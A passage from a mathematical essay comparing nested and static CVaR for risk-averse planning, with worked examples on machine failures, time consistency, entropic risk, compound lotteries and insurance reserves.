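Machine B fails with probability 0.02³ = 0.000008, and its static CVaR is 20 times this, or 0.00016. Nested CVaR is computed backwards from the last step, where a fault has a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.02. The risk value is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 one step earlier and 0.4³ = 0.064 at the start.

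| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failure probability | 0.00996 | 0.000008 |
| Static CVaR, ε = 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.00016 |
| Nested CVaR, ε = 0.05 at each step | 0.183 | 0.064 |
| Nested value divided by static value | 0.92 | 400 |
| Equivalent tail share | 0.054 | 0.000125 |

Machine A has more steps, but nesting hardly changes its value. As with the slips towards the lava, the effect of nesting depends on how many unlucky steps the loss requires, which is one for machine A and three for machine B. If a loss requires k faults in a row, each with probability q no greater than ε, static CVaR is qᵏ/ε and nested CVaR is (q/ε)ᵏ. Nested CVaR is therefore (1/ε)ᵏ⁻¹ times static CVaR, the largest ratio that k stages allow.

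| Faults required (q = 0.02) | Actual probability | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.16 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.00016 | 0.064 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.00000016 | 0.0000032 | 0.0256 | 8,000 |

For machine A, nested CVaR is even slightly lower than static CVaR, as it was for two moves directly above the lava. When the nested adversary raises the chance of a fault, the chance of a quiet step falls from 0.999 to 0.98. This reduction accumulates, so a failure at the tenth step becomes only about 16.8 times as likely. The static adversary can make up for the quiet steps because its limit applies to the whole path. By the tenth step the running tail share has fallen from 0.05 to 0.041, so the adversary can multiply the chance of a fault by 24. The difference grows with time, and after 52 steps static CVaR for such a machine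 has reached 1, while nested CVaR is about 0.65.

The static adversary's factor of 24 at a single step exceeds the nested limits, and the nested adversary's factor of 8,000 on a path exceeds the static limit. Neither adversary's set of allowed probabilities contains the other's, so Iancu and colleagues' test confirms that neither measure is always more cautious.

Nested CVaR can also change which machine a planner buys. Machine A is about 1,240 times as likely to fail as machine B, but its nested CVaR is less than three times as high. If a failure of machine B caused a loss of 3 instead of 1, nested CVaR would be 0.192 for B and 0.183 for A, so the planner would choose A. Her expected loss would be about 415 times as high as with B. Static CVaR would still be much lower for B.

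The same effect makes backups look less useful than they are. A backup that fails with probability 0.02 makes machine B fifty times safer but reduces the nested value only from 0.16 to 0.064. Backups that fail with probability 0.05, the tail share, would not reduce the nested value at all, just as a longer chain of moves did not change the nested value of the remote −5.

Osogami considered a single limit too inflexible, partly because a small ε makes the adversary ignore good outcomes. His more general measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at several tail shares. For example, giving equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at 0.05 reduces the factor on a fault's probability from 20 to 10.5, and reduces the nested value for machine B to 0.0093. That is still about 110 times the value from applying the same mixture once to the whole path, so using a milder measure at each step reduces the compounding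 but does not remove it.

A planner might instead look for a time-consistent measure that never falls below static CVaR. Iancu and colleagues show that the lowest such measure comes from making the static set rectangular. For machine B, this measure is more cautious than nested CVaR. The static set includes some models that make a first fault very unlikely but the next two certain if it occurs, and others that raise the chance of a first fault to 0.4. A rectangular set must also include a model that combines the 0.4 chance of a first fault with the certainty of the next two, so the machine fails with probability 0.4.

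### Is a fresh error at every step believable?

The adversary has to be believable only if the original probabilities may be wrong. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes uncertainty due to chance, which remains even with a perfect model, from uncertainty due to ignorance, which more data can reduce. If machine B's fault probabilities are exactly right, the adversary only expresses how heavily the planner weighs bad luck. If they may be wrong, the limit on how far the adversary can change them becomes a claim about how wrong they could be.

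On the second reading, the planner averages over chance within the worst model. Rigter considers this natural for a plan that will run many times, because good and bad luck then average out. For a fleet of 1,000 type B machines, the nested value corresponds to an average of 64 failures if every fault is 20 times as likely as assumed. Rigter also warns that planning for the worst model can be overly conservative, since it may sacrifice performance in most cases to improve it in a very unlikely one.

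*Lightning does not strike twice*, a 2012 paper by Mannor, Mebel and Xu that Chow and colleagues cite as a precedent, limits how many parameters can deviate along a path. *ACReL* (2021), which describes a method for training programs against an adversary, also sets one budget for the whole run. Its reasons are that limits for single steps are hard to choose and that an adversary who can't do the worst at every step is "an arguably more plausible scenario".

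That argument is weaker when one mistake affects every step. If machine B's fault probability is recorded as 0.02 but is really 0.4, the machine fails with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. This is exactly the nested value, and a single persistent error is enough to produce it, without an adversary who acts afresh at each step. Static CVaR covers a much smaller error because its limit of 20 is shared across the steps. If the error is the same at each step, the limit allows a factor of about 2.7 per step, which covers a true fault probability of at most 0.054. This factor shrinks as more faults are required for failure, and with ten it would be only 1.35.

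Suppose instead that the faults have a common cause, such as a power cut, so that the second and third always follow the first. Machine B then fails with probability 0.02, which is 125 times the static value of 0.00016 but below the nested value of 0.064. For an engineer who is unsure whether the safeguards are independent, the nested value is the more useful warning. It exceeds 0.02 only by coincidence, though, because the nested adversary can raise the probability of a later fault to 0.4 but cannot make the fault certain.

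Separate limits are harder to defend when the worst error would have to change direction, as with the coin that favours tails after heads and heads after tails. A rectangular set can even include models that contradict something the planner knows. Suppose she draws a ball from an urn of red, blue and green balls, knows that exactly a third of them are red, and will first learn whether her ball is green. The chance of green could be as high as 2/3, and the chance of red, given that the ball isn't green, could be as low as 1/3. These two extremes belong to different urns, but a rectangular set must also include their combination, which gives red a probability of 1/9 instead of the known 1/3. Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but argue that without it one needs further assumptions about how the decision-maker's successive selves settle their conflicts.

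Epstein and Schneider's *IID*, a second paper from the same year, distinguishes experiments that are identical from experiments that an observer merely can't tell apart. If machine B uses the same component three times, the component's fault probability is one unknown number, and the natural worry is a single error in estimating it that persists across all three uses. Three components from different makers may look alike but have different fault rates. Each estimate could then be wrong in its own way, but it would be surprising if all three were wrong by a factor of 20 in the same direction.

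The limit also does not depend on how much evidence supports the original probabilities. If engineers have counted 200 faults in 10,000 independent trials, they can rule out a fault probability of 0.4. Yet ε = 0.05 still allows the estimate of 0.02 to be multiplied by up to 20, just as it would if that estimate were a guess. A planner who wants protection from ignorance would do better to set the limit from her data and lower it as she collects more. She could still plan backward with limits set this way at each step, because Epstein and Schneider's result does not restrict which probabilities are allowed at any one step.

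Chow and colleagues tested how well a plan made with a shared budget works when the map is inaccurate. A simulated vehicle had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 squares with 80 obstacles, and each move had a 5 per cent chance of going to a random neighbouring square. They planned one route for the lowest average cost and another for static CVaR at ε = 0.11. Then they moved each obstacle to a neighbouring square with probability one half, and ran each plan 400 times over 20 altered maps.

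The first plan failed more than 120 times and the cautious plan five times. On successful runs, the cautious route's cost was only about 4 per cent higher. The gain is large, but it doesn't confirm the theorem about the budget. Moving an obstacle turns a safe square into a fatal one, and no reweighting of the original outcomes can do that. The vehicle may have benefited just from keeping its distance. The test also didn't include a nested plan, so it can't show that the shared budget provides enough caution where separate limits would provide too much.

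### Planning with a shared budget

A shared budget makes planning harder, because what the adversary can still do depends on what has already happened. Chow and colleagues note that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general for robust decision problems without rectangular sets, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They expected static CVaR to be an exception. Their algorithm tracks the running tail share along with the state and works backward over both. At each step the adversary divides the budget among the possible next states, and the agent then acts according to the share it receives.

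Godbout and Durand identify the problem, which a small example written in losses illustrates. The example uses ε = 1/2, and a fair coin selects one of two branches. On the first branch, the agent chooses between a sure loss of 4 and a gamble that loses 12 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. On the second, the loss is 2. If the agent always takes the sure loss, the worst half of outcomes is the first branch, and static CVaR is 4. If it always gambles, static CVaR is 4.5. The lowest attainable static CVaR is therefore 4.

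Chow and colleagues' recursion gives 3.5. If the adversary puts all the weight on the first branch, the running tail share there becomes 1, so the agent is risk-neutral and gambles, which gives an average loss of 3. If the adversary leaves the branches equally likely, the running share stays at 1/2 and the agent accepts the sure loss, and the average loss over the two branches is also 3. The adversary does best with a weight of 3/4 on the first branch. Both options then have a value of 4 there, and the total is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5.

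The recursion is too optimistic because it lets the agent change its choice in response to the adversary's weights. The agent actually has one plan, and the worst half of outcomes depends on that plan. If it takes the sure loss, the worst half is the whole first branch, which corresponds to a running share of 1. But the recursion has the agent gamble at that share. Since the two options tie at the weight of 3/4, the recursion might also select the gamble, whose true value is 4.5.

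Godbout and Durand find the same contradiction in a problem from Hau and colleagues, also with a starting share of 1/2. The true worst case requires a running share of 1 at the point of choice, but the plan takes the action in question only when the share is 1/2 or less. For problems with finitely many steps and plans without deliberate randomness, they prove that the recursion never overstates a plan's tail loss. Its value is correct if and only if some assignment of running shares fits both the true worst case and the plan's own actions. Any error is therefore an underestimate of the tail loss, which is the dangerous direction for a safety calculation.

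If a given plan's actions depend only on the state and not on the running share, the recursion always computes its static CVaR correctly. Errors can arise when the program searches for the best plan, because it can choose actions that exploit the gap between the recursion's value and the true one.

In the problem from Hau and colleagues, there is also no single policy that is best for every starting share. At one state the agent has three actions, and a different one is best for starting shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The running share on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the running share must therefore choose the same action each time, which is wrong for at least two of the starting shares. Godbout and Durand recommend planning for one chosen tail share at a time, as older methods do by tracking the accumulated reward. They still see a practical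 advantage in the running share because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas an accumulated reward can grow without limit.

Nested CVaR avoids this difficulty because its adversary has the same limit at every step, whatever happened before, so the backward calculation gives the plan's true nested value.

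## The same distribution of losses revealed in different ways

An adversary who gets a new limit at every step gains from having more steps. Nested CVaR therefore depends on how the uncertainty unfolds as well as on the final losses, so two plans that lead to the same losses with the same probabilities can have different nested values. A risk measure is law-invariant if it always gives the same value to losses with the same probability distribution. Unlike static CVaR, nested CVaR is not law-invariant.

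### Two plans with one distribution

*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this for programs trained from human feedback, where people compare pairs of complete runs. Two policies have the same distribution of total rewards, so at ε = 0.2 both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. Nested CVaR therefore ranks one policy above the other, even though people who see only finished runs would have no grounds for preferring either.

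The idea is right, but the rewards printed with the example can't produce these values. The tree starts with a fair coin toss, the next move has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and every reward is a multiple of 0.1. At ε = 0.2, a nested value must therefore be a multiple of 0.05 and a static value a multiple of 0.025. The list of rewards also has two rewards for the same state and action, and it omits another state.

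The same tree works with other numbers, written here as losses. A fair coin leads to a bad or a good branch, and then an event occurs with probability 0.1.

| | Loss on the bad branch | Loss on the good branch |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered plan | 7 if the event occurs, otherwise 5 | 3 either way |
| Spread plan | 3 if the event occurs, otherwise 5 | 7 if the event occurs, otherwise 3 |

Both plans lose 7 with probability 0.05, 5 with probability 0.45 and 3 with probability 0.5. The worst 20% of outcomes consists of 5 percentage points with a loss of 7 and 15 with a loss of 5, so static CVaR is 5.5 for both plans.

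Nested CVaR is calculated first on each branch. On the clustered plan's bad branch, the worst fifth is half 7 and half 5, so the branch has a value of 6. The good branch has a value of 3. The spread plan has a value of 5 on both branches, because the worst fifth is all 5 on the bad branch and half 7, half 3 on the good one. Before the coin toss, the worst fifth lies entirely within the worse branch.

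| At ε = 0.2 | Clustered plan | Spread plan |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR after the bad branch | 6 | 5 |
| CVaR after the good branch | 3 | 5 |
| Nested CVaR | 6 | 5 |
| Static CVaR | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Equivalent tail share | 0.10 | 0.55 |

So even someone who knows ε and the full distribution of losses can't work out the equivalent tail share or tell whether the nested value is above or below the static one.

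The spread plan is awkward for static CVaR as well, because its CVaR is 5.5 today but will be 5 tomorrow on either branch. A manager with a risk limit of 5.2 would reject the plan today, knowing she will accept it tomorrow whatever happens. *An Algorithm for Sequential Tail Value at Risk* (Roorda, 2009) counts this as a severe kind of time inconsistency. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Liu, 2023) shows that it affects a family of measures that, like CVaR, weight outcomes by rank and give worse outcomes more weight. These measures keep only a weaker form of consistency, in which the average of tomorrow's values never exceeds today's value.

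Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) argue in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that ordinary law invariance is too strong a requirement when information arrives over time. They replace it with adapted law invariance, which requires equal values only when two losses have the same distribution and the same pattern of revelation. With two stages, this means comparing the chances of facing each possible distribution tomorrow. The two plans differ by this standard because the clustered plan has an even chance of leading to a sure loss of 3, while the spread plan never does. They prove that, under mild conditions, a time-consistent measure is adapted law-invariant if and only if it is a chain of one-stage measures that are each law-invariant in the ordinary sense. Nested CVaR is such a chain, so its value depends only on the tree of probabilities.

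When the tail share ε is the same at every stage, timing alone makes no difference to nested CVaR, but splitting the uncertainty over several stages does. Beiglböck and colleagues compare a loss that the planner learns about at the first stage with an equally likely one that she learns about at the second. If each is a loss of 1 with probability 0.02, both have a nested value of 0.4 at ε = 0.05, because the stage without news leaves the value unchanged. If ε were instead 0.05 at the first stage and 0.5 at the second, the value would be 0.4 for the loss revealed at the first stage and 0.04 for the one revealed at the second.

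This makes nested CVaR harder to estimate. The planner can't distinguish the clustered plan from the spread plan using a record of final losses, however long, so she also needs to know what she would have learned at each stage. However, *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2018) shows that if the loss responds smoothly to events, nested CVaR changes only slightly between two models that are close in the nested distance, which accounts for differences in what is learned over time as well as in final outcomes.

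### Cutting a normal loss into steps

Suppose that a firm's loss over a year follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in millions. Static CVaR at ε = 0.05 is 2.06, the average of the worst twentieth of that distribution. Now suppose that the loss accumulates in n equal and independent steps. Each step has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so its CVaR is 2.06/√n. The steps are independent, so each adds this amount to the nested value whatever has happened before:

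nested CVaR = n × 2.06/√n = 2.06 × √n.

The firm's annual loss has the same distribution whatever n is, but its nested value is 4.1 with quarterly steps and 7.1 with monthly ones. As the steps get shorter, the equivalent tail shares shrink much faster than the nested values grow.

| Steps | Nested CVaR, ε = 0.05 at each step | Equivalent tail share | ε at each step that would keep the value at 2.06 |
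|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4.13 | 0.00005 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 7.15 | about 10⁻¹² | 0.63 |
| 100 | 20.6 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 0.89 |

With four steps, the planner who believed she was guarding against the worst 5 per cent of years is guarding against the worst 5 in 100,000. With a hundred steps, the share is too small to check against data or to have any practical meaning.

In this special case, the nested value is the average loss in years when every step falls in its own worst 5 per cent. With four quarterly steps, such a year occurs about once in 160,000 years, and with a hundred steps its probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰. These probabilities are smaller than the equivalent tail shares because in most very bad years the losses are less evenly spread across the steps. This interpretation depends on the steps being independent and their losses adding up.

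As the steps shrink, the value grows without limit. The noise in a step of length Δt is proportional to √Δt, while the number of steps is proportional to 1/Δt. If each step adds a fixed multiple of its noise, the total is proportional to 1/√Δt.

Pichler and Schlotter (2020), in *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance*, found the same problem in the binomial model of a share price, where the price moves up or down by a small factor at each step. They used the mean semi-deviation, which is the mean loss plus β times the average amount by which losses exceed that mean. For a cautious buyer, nesting this measure amounts to lowering the probability of an upward move. When up and down are about equally likely and β = 0.5, the probability falls from 1/2 to 3/8, however short the step. The price the buyer would pay therefore falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, even though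 the share is the same.

Finer time steps barely change the nested value when failures are sudden. Machine A, which fails at its first fault, had a nested value of 0.183 over ten steps. If an engineer divides the same running time into ever finer steps and keeps the total chance of a fault the same, the value settles at 0.181. The adversary can still multiply the chance of a fault in each step by at most 20, but that chance is now smaller. As the steps get finer, the nested value at a fixed ε therefore grows without limit for losses that build up through many small random movements, but not for losses caused by a single rare event.

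### Making each step less cautious

An obvious remedy is to use a milder measure when the steps are shorter. Stadje shows in *Extending dynamic convex risk measures from discrete time to continuous time* that a large class of continuous-time risk measures are limits of nested ones, provided that one rescales the one-period measures suitably as the steps shrink. His 2010 talk, *Extending Time-consistent Convex Risk Measures from Discrete to Continuous Time*, includes CVaR among the measures he extends this way.

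Pichler and Schlotter give a condition for the rescaling. When the measure chosen for steps of length Δt is applied to a normal movement with variance Δt, the result divided by Δt must approach a finite number s as Δt shrinks. They call a family of measures divisible if it satisfies this condition and a bound on its response to other losses. For the firm's loss, a planner could use a weighted average of the mean and CVaR at 0.05, with a weight of √Δt on CVaR. That weight is 1/2 for quarterly steps and 1/10 for a hundred steps, and the nested value is 2.06 in both cases. She could instead raise ε, as in the last column of the table, but with a hundred steps CVaR would then average the worst 89 per cent of outcomes at each step rather than the worst 5 per cent.

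Pichler and Schlotter's main result is that, in the limit, all coherent risk measures with the same s, including CVaR and the mean semi-deviation, give the same value for losses driven by continuous random motion. Each measure shifts the average course of the process against the planner by up to s standard deviations per unit of time. Pichler and Schlotter link s to the Sharpe ratio, the extra return that investors expect for each unit of volatility, which gives s a meaning in finance that nested CVaR lacks.

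The rescaling corrects the value of the firm's total loss, but the nested measure still treats other losses differently from static CVaR and is much more cautious about remote ones. Suppose the firm loses 1 only if the year's total exceeds four standard deviations, an event with probability of about 0.00003. Static CVaR at 0.05 multiplies this probability by 20 and gives 0.0006. With s = 2.06, the rescaled nested measure in the limit shifts the average by 2.06 standard deviations. The threshold is then only 1.94 standard deviations away, and the value is 0.026, more than 800 times the true probability.

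For sudden failures, the same rescaling makes the planner less cautious than she should be. The weighted average can multiply the probability of a fault by at most 1 + 19/√n. This is 2.9 with a hundred steps and 1.19 with ten thousand, so in the limit the planner gives failures no extra weight. Pichler and Schlotter restrict their analysis to continuous motion, where this difficulty doesn't arise. But a planner who faces both market fluctuations and breakdowns can't use this one rescaling for both. If she keeps ε fixed, the fluctuations dominate, and if she rescales it to limit their effect, she loses her protection against breakdowns.

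### The one family with both properties

Rescaling keeps time consistency, but ε is no longer fixed. Shapiro and Li report that the mean and the maximum are the only coherent measures that are time consistent and depend only on the distribution of losses, so no other version of CVaR can have both properties. The normal loss gives a short proof.

Under a coherent, law-invariant measure, doubling a loss doubles its value, so a normal loss with mean zero has a value of k times its standard deviation, where k is a constant that depends on the measure. For CVaR at 0.05, k is 2.06. If such a loss has standard deviation 1 and is split into two independent steps of equal variance, each step has a standard deviation of 1/√2. Time consistency makes the values of the steps add up to √2 × k, while law invariance requires the total to remain k. A finite k can meet both requirements only if it is zero,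 and the mean is the only coherent, law-invariant measure with a k of zero. The maximum also meets both requirements, because a normal loss has no largest value and k is therefore infinite. The same argument applies to an average of CVaRs at several tail shares, as Osogami proposed, with a different value of k.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved a more general theorem that doesn't assume coherence. It requires the measure to be time consistent and, as seen from the start, law-invariant. It also requires some basic properties: a larger loss never has a lower value, no loss at all has a value of zero, adding a sure amount to a loss adds that amount to its value, and a possible loss with no offsetting gain always has a positive value. The last of these is called relevance. Finally, each period must bring new randomness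 that is rich enough to generate any distribution of losses. Only one family of measures satisfies all these conditions, the entropic risk measures:

entropic risk[Z] = (1/γ) × log E[exp(γZ)].

The parameter γ sets the degree of caution. As γ approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean, and as γ grows to infinity, it approaches the largest possible loss. A negative γ describes someone who seeks risk. Kupper and Schachermayer worked with infinitely many periods, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that the result already holds for two, so shortening the horizon does not avoid it.

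The theorem becomes less mysterious if one separates its two steps. Time consistency allows a planner to replace the gamble she will face on some branch by a sure amount with the same value. Under law invariance, she can do the same to any part of a distribution, whether or not it corresponds to a branch. That freedom of substitution leads to expected utility, in which a loss has the value

u⁻¹(E[u(Z)])

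for some increasing function u. One converts each loss with u, takes an ordinary average and converts back. The rule about sure amounts then fixes the shape of u. The extra amount that the planner would pay to avoid a gamble may not depend on how much she has already lost, and only linear and exponential functions have this property.

In the two-coin example, the loss is 8 after two tails and 0 otherwise. When exp(8γ) = 9, so that γ is about 0.275, applying the measure once gives (1/γ) × log(3/4 + 9/4) = 4. Applying it in stages gives (1/γ) × log 5, or about 5.86, after a first tail and 0 after a first head. The value before the first toss is then (1/γ) × log(1/2 + 5/2), which is also 4. By contrast, CVaR at ε = 1/2 gave 4 when applied once and 8 when applied in stages.

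The entropic risk of the normal loss is also the same however the loss is divided into steps. It equals γ/2 times the variance, and the variances of independent steps add up to the total variance. CVaR instead depends on standard deviations, whose sum grows with the number of steps.

Entropic risk also has drawbacks. *DP for dynamic risk measures* points out that doubling a loss doesn't double its entropic risk, so preferences can depend on whether one counts in dollars or cents. Converting γ along with the currency fixes this, but the scale of the losses still matters. If the loss after two tails rises from 8 to 16, its entropic risk at the same γ rises from 4 to 11.1. Entropic risk is also infinite at any positive γ for heavy-tailed losses, such as lognormal ones, although CVaR is finite for them.

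Entropic risk has a further drawback, which comes from the same property that makes it consistent. It adds up over independent losses, so a firm that insures 1,000 independent houses must count exactly 1,000 times the risk of one. Static CVaR for the whole pool is less than 1,000 times that of one house, because bad luck with one house will usually coincide with better luck elsewhere. A measure that was reduced by pooling houses would also be reduced by pooling months, and then dividing the year into months would change its value.

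### What else could give way

A planner who wants neither entropic risk nor nested CVaR has to drop one of the theorem's other conditions, such as the rule about sure amounts. Kupper and Schachermayer show that without this rule, and with some continuity conditions, the measures that remain have the general form u⁻¹(E[u(Z)]). *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same in continuous time. Entropic risk is the only option if the rule is kept, and dropping it allows many others, including some in which u changes over time.

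For example, a planner whose losses are never negative could square them, take the average and then take the square root. For the two coins this gives √(64/4) = 4, whether computed in one step or two, and doubling the loss now doubles the value. But adding a sure loss of 1 raises the value only to √21, or about 4.6, instead of 5. This is a serious defect if the value is meant to be the amount of money to set aside. This class also excludes CVaR, because CVaR ignores differences among the losses outside the tail, while the average of a strictly increasing function of the loss depends on them.

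The planner could also accept a weaker form of time consistency, in which today's value never lies above all of tomorrow's possible values or below all of them. Roorda describes a measure that meets this condition, called sequential tail value-at-risk. The product of the adversary's factors is again limited to 1/ε, but the limit applies from every point in the tree to the end, as well as from the start. At ε = 0.2, the clustered plan has a value of 5.5, the same as its static value. The spread plan has a value of 5, so its value is no longer certain to fall from 5.5 to 5. Caution doesn't build up as it does in nested CVaR, because the measure never exceeds static CVaR over the whole period.

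It still gives the two plans different values, so it isn't law-invariant. Like static CVaR, it also reverses its ranking of the two-coin gamble and the sure cost of 7 after a first tail. Roorda needs a more complex algorithm than a single backward pass to compute it.

### Is a gamble on gambles just a gamble?

Decision theorists had met the same conflict with compound lotteries, whose prizes are tickets for further lotteries. Most textbooks assume that a person judges a compound lottery only by its final probabilities, so a half chance of a ticket that wins half the time is as good as a single ticket that wins a quarter of the time. This assumption, called the reduction axiom, corresponds to law invariance.

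In *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (1990), Uzi Segal separated reduction from compound independence, the principle that replacing a second-stage ticket with a better one always improves the whole lottery. Compound independence corresponds to time consistency. Segal showed that anyone with complete and continuous preferences who accepts both principles must maximise expected utility. He therefore studied people who keep compound independence and drop reduction. They value each ticket first and then value the lottery over those values. Nested CVaR has this form, while static CVaR satisfies reduction but not compound independence.

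In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, David Dillenberger (2010) studied when such people prefer to have all the uncertainty resolved at once. He assumed that they don't care whether a one-stage lottery takes place early or late, which is also true of nested CVaR with a constant ε. He found that they always weakly prefer a single resolution if and only if, whenever they think a gamble is at least as good as a certain amount, they still think so after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third prospect.

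CVaR violates this condition. On the good branch of the spread plan, the gamble between 7 and 3 has a CVaR of 5 at ε = 0.2, so it is as good as a sure loss of 5. But when each is mixed equally with the bad branch, the mixture with the sure loss has a CVaR of 5 and the mixture with the gamble has a CVaR of 5.5. A planner who uses nested CVaR would therefore rather learn the result of the spread plan in stages, at a value of 5, than all at once, at 5.5. She would rather learn the result of the clustered plan all at once, because stages raise its value from 5.5 to 6, so her preference depends on the plan.

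These preferences can make her accept a sure loss to get information she can't use, or to avoid it. With the clustered plan, she would accept a sure loss of up to 0.5 to prevent anyone from telling her the result of the coin toss, although she has no decision to make between the toss and the end. Accepting a loss in exchange for less monitoring is a strange result for a safety measure, and she would even refuse some useful information. Suppose that hearing about the bad branch early would let her reduce every loss on it by 0.3. She would still turn the report down, because the nested value would be 5.7 with it and 5.5 without it, even though the report would lower her average loss by 0.15 and bring the plan's static CVaR down to 5.2.

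Those who defend reduction can also point out that people bear only the final losses. If a bad report halfway through the year causes harm, because a lender withdraws or a regulator steps in, the planner should include that harm in the losses, and a law-invariant measure will then reflect it. Otherwise, it's hard to say why the report should make an identical distribution of losses worse.

The best reply is that the planner has to get through the intermediate stages. Suppose she must hold a reserve equal to the current risk value at every date. With the clustered plan, a reserve of 5.5 would be too small after the bad branch, where she needs 6, and she might not be able to raise the difference then. The nested value of 6 is enough on both branches. In principle she could put a price on the shortfall and add it to the losses, but she may not know that price, and she doesn't need it to calculate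 the nested value. With the spread plan, the nested value is only 5, which is enough on either branch, and a static reserve of 5.5 would be larger than she ever needs.

This reply works only if the stages are dates on which something happens, such as a decision, a payment or a check on reserves. But a model's stages are often set by something else, such as the time step of a simulation or the control frequency of a robot. Halving such a step can multiply the nested value of a normal loss by 1.4, even though the losses and the planner's options for responding to them stay the same.

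## Insurance reserves and investment portfolios

An insurer that guarantees a return over ten years must show at each valuation date that it holds enough money, so one bad year can force it to raise capital long before it pays a claim. Insurers call CVaR the conditional tail expectation (CTE). Regulators in Canada and the United States adopted it as a capital standard, according to the Society of Actuaries' Risk Management Newsletter (2004). In *The Iterated CTE*, Hardy and Wirch (2004) extended it to several periods as the iterated CTE, which is the same measure as nested CVaR.

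### Reserves for a ten-year guarantee

Hardy and Wirch showed that the iterated CTE is coherent and consistent in Riedel's sense, derived formulas for lognormal losses and applied the measure to a policy linked to the stock market. Hardy's summary in Mathematisches Forschungsinstitut Oberwolfach's *Mini-Workshop* (2008) describes such a policy. The customer pays a single premium into a fund, from which the insurer deducts a regular charge. At death or after ten years, the customer receives the value of the fund or the original premium, whichever is larger. A customer who surrenders the policy early has no guarantee. The insurer doesn't hedge and covers the whole risk with capital held in bonds. In Hardy's model, the market switches at random between two regimes, each with its own average return and volatility.

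A static reserve in such a case may not last until the next valuation. Boyle, Hardy and Vorst (2005), in *Life after VaR*, demonstrate this with an options trade. A trader wants to make $1 million in seven days without breaching a VaR limit. With the share price at 100, she buys a million call options at a strike price of 87, sells a million at 88, and pays the difference by selling about 226 million put options at 87. She makes the $1 million if the share ends at 88 or higher, which has a probability of 99.42 per cent. VaR at ε = 0.01 is therefore zero, although a fall below 87 would be ruinous.

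Static CVaR at the same ε is $90.6 million, so it does reflect the danger. But if a risk manager recalculates it the next day, there is a 27.6 per cent chance that the new requirement will exceed the money set aside. The chance of this happening at least once during the seven days is about 36 per cent.

A nested reserve makes such shortfalls rarer because today's reserve is the CVaR of what the insurer will need at the next stage, including any payment due then. Since CVaR is never lower than VaR, the chance that the reserve is too small at the next stage is at most ε. With the clustered plan, the nested reserve was enough on both branches, but only because each branch was more likely than ε.

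This protection requires a large reserve. Boyle and colleagues recalculated the reserve for the options trade once, at the end of the third day, using ε = 0.01 for the last four days and a much milder ε of 0.25 for the first three. The nested reserve was $206 million, more than twice the static one, and using 0.01 at both stages would have raised it further. They considered such amounts too high for a practical capital requirement, but still saw a use for the measure when one party is locked into a contract, as an insurer usually is.

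A simplified version of Hardy's policy shows what happens over ten years. Suppose that the premium is 100 and that there are no charges, deaths or interest. The fund's yearly logarithmic returns are independent and normal, with mean 0.07 and standard deviation 0.18. The insurer pays any shortfall below 100 after ten years, which has an 11 per cent chance of occurring. At ε = 0.05, the worst twentieth of returns over h years multiplies the fund, on average, by

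f(h) = exp(0.0862h) × Φ(−1.645 − 0.18√h)/0.05,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Over ten years this factor is 0.635, so the static reserve is 100 − 63.5 = 36.5. Over one year it is 0.741. The nested calculation applies the yearly factor ten times, which leaves only 5 per cent of the fund and requires a reserve of 95.

| When the insurer recalculates | Reserve per 100 of premium |
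|---|---|
| Never (static CVaR) | 36.5 |
| Once, after five years | 60.9 |
| Every year | 95.0 |
| Every month | 100.0 |

The guarantee can cost at most 100, so with monthly steps the insurer reserves for the complete loss of the fund. In return, it seldom has to add money. The static requirement has a 37 per cent chance of being higher a year later, compared with 2 per cent for the requirement with yearly nesting.

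Taking the CVaR of next year's static reserve, which looks only one year ahead, gives a reserve of 53.4. If the regulator applies the same rule again next year, there is again a 37 per cent chance that it demands a larger reserve, because the rule then looks a further year ahead. To make increases rare under the regulator's rule, the insurer has to base this year's reserve on next year's, next year's on that of the year after, and so on to the end of the contract.

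Devolder and Lebègue (2014), in *Iterated VaR or CTE Measures*, studied a pension fund that promises a fixed return and likewise found that iterated measures can make solvency capital expensive. They advise attention to the safety level, but there is little guidance on how to choose it. Allan Brender noted at the Oberwolfach workshop that little is known about which stress levels are consistent with each other across time horizons.

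### When a reserve counts as a loss

The main objection to the iterated CTE comes from Roorda and Schumacher (2008), in *How to apply Tail Value at Risk over multiple time steps*. In their example, a planner applies CVaR at ε = 0.01 over ten steps to a lognormal loss. The result is an average over an event with probability 10⁻²⁰, which they call an "absurd accumulation of conservatism". For the simplified policy, the corresponding event is ten consecutive years that each fall in their own worst 5 per cent, with a probability of about 10⁻¹³. Caution doesn't accumulate for every loss, as machine A showed, but it does for a guarantee that becomes very costly only after a long run of bad years.

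In *Time Consistency Conditions for Acceptability Measures*, a 2005 working paper published in a journal in 2007, Roorda and Schumacher explain where the excess comes from by comparing two positions over two years. Each year is bad with probability 0.01, and ε is 0.05. Position X loses 20 if the first year is bad, and position Y loses 100 if both years are bad.

| | Position X | Position Y |
|---|---|---|
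| Probability of a loss | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Expected loss | 0.2 | 0.01 |
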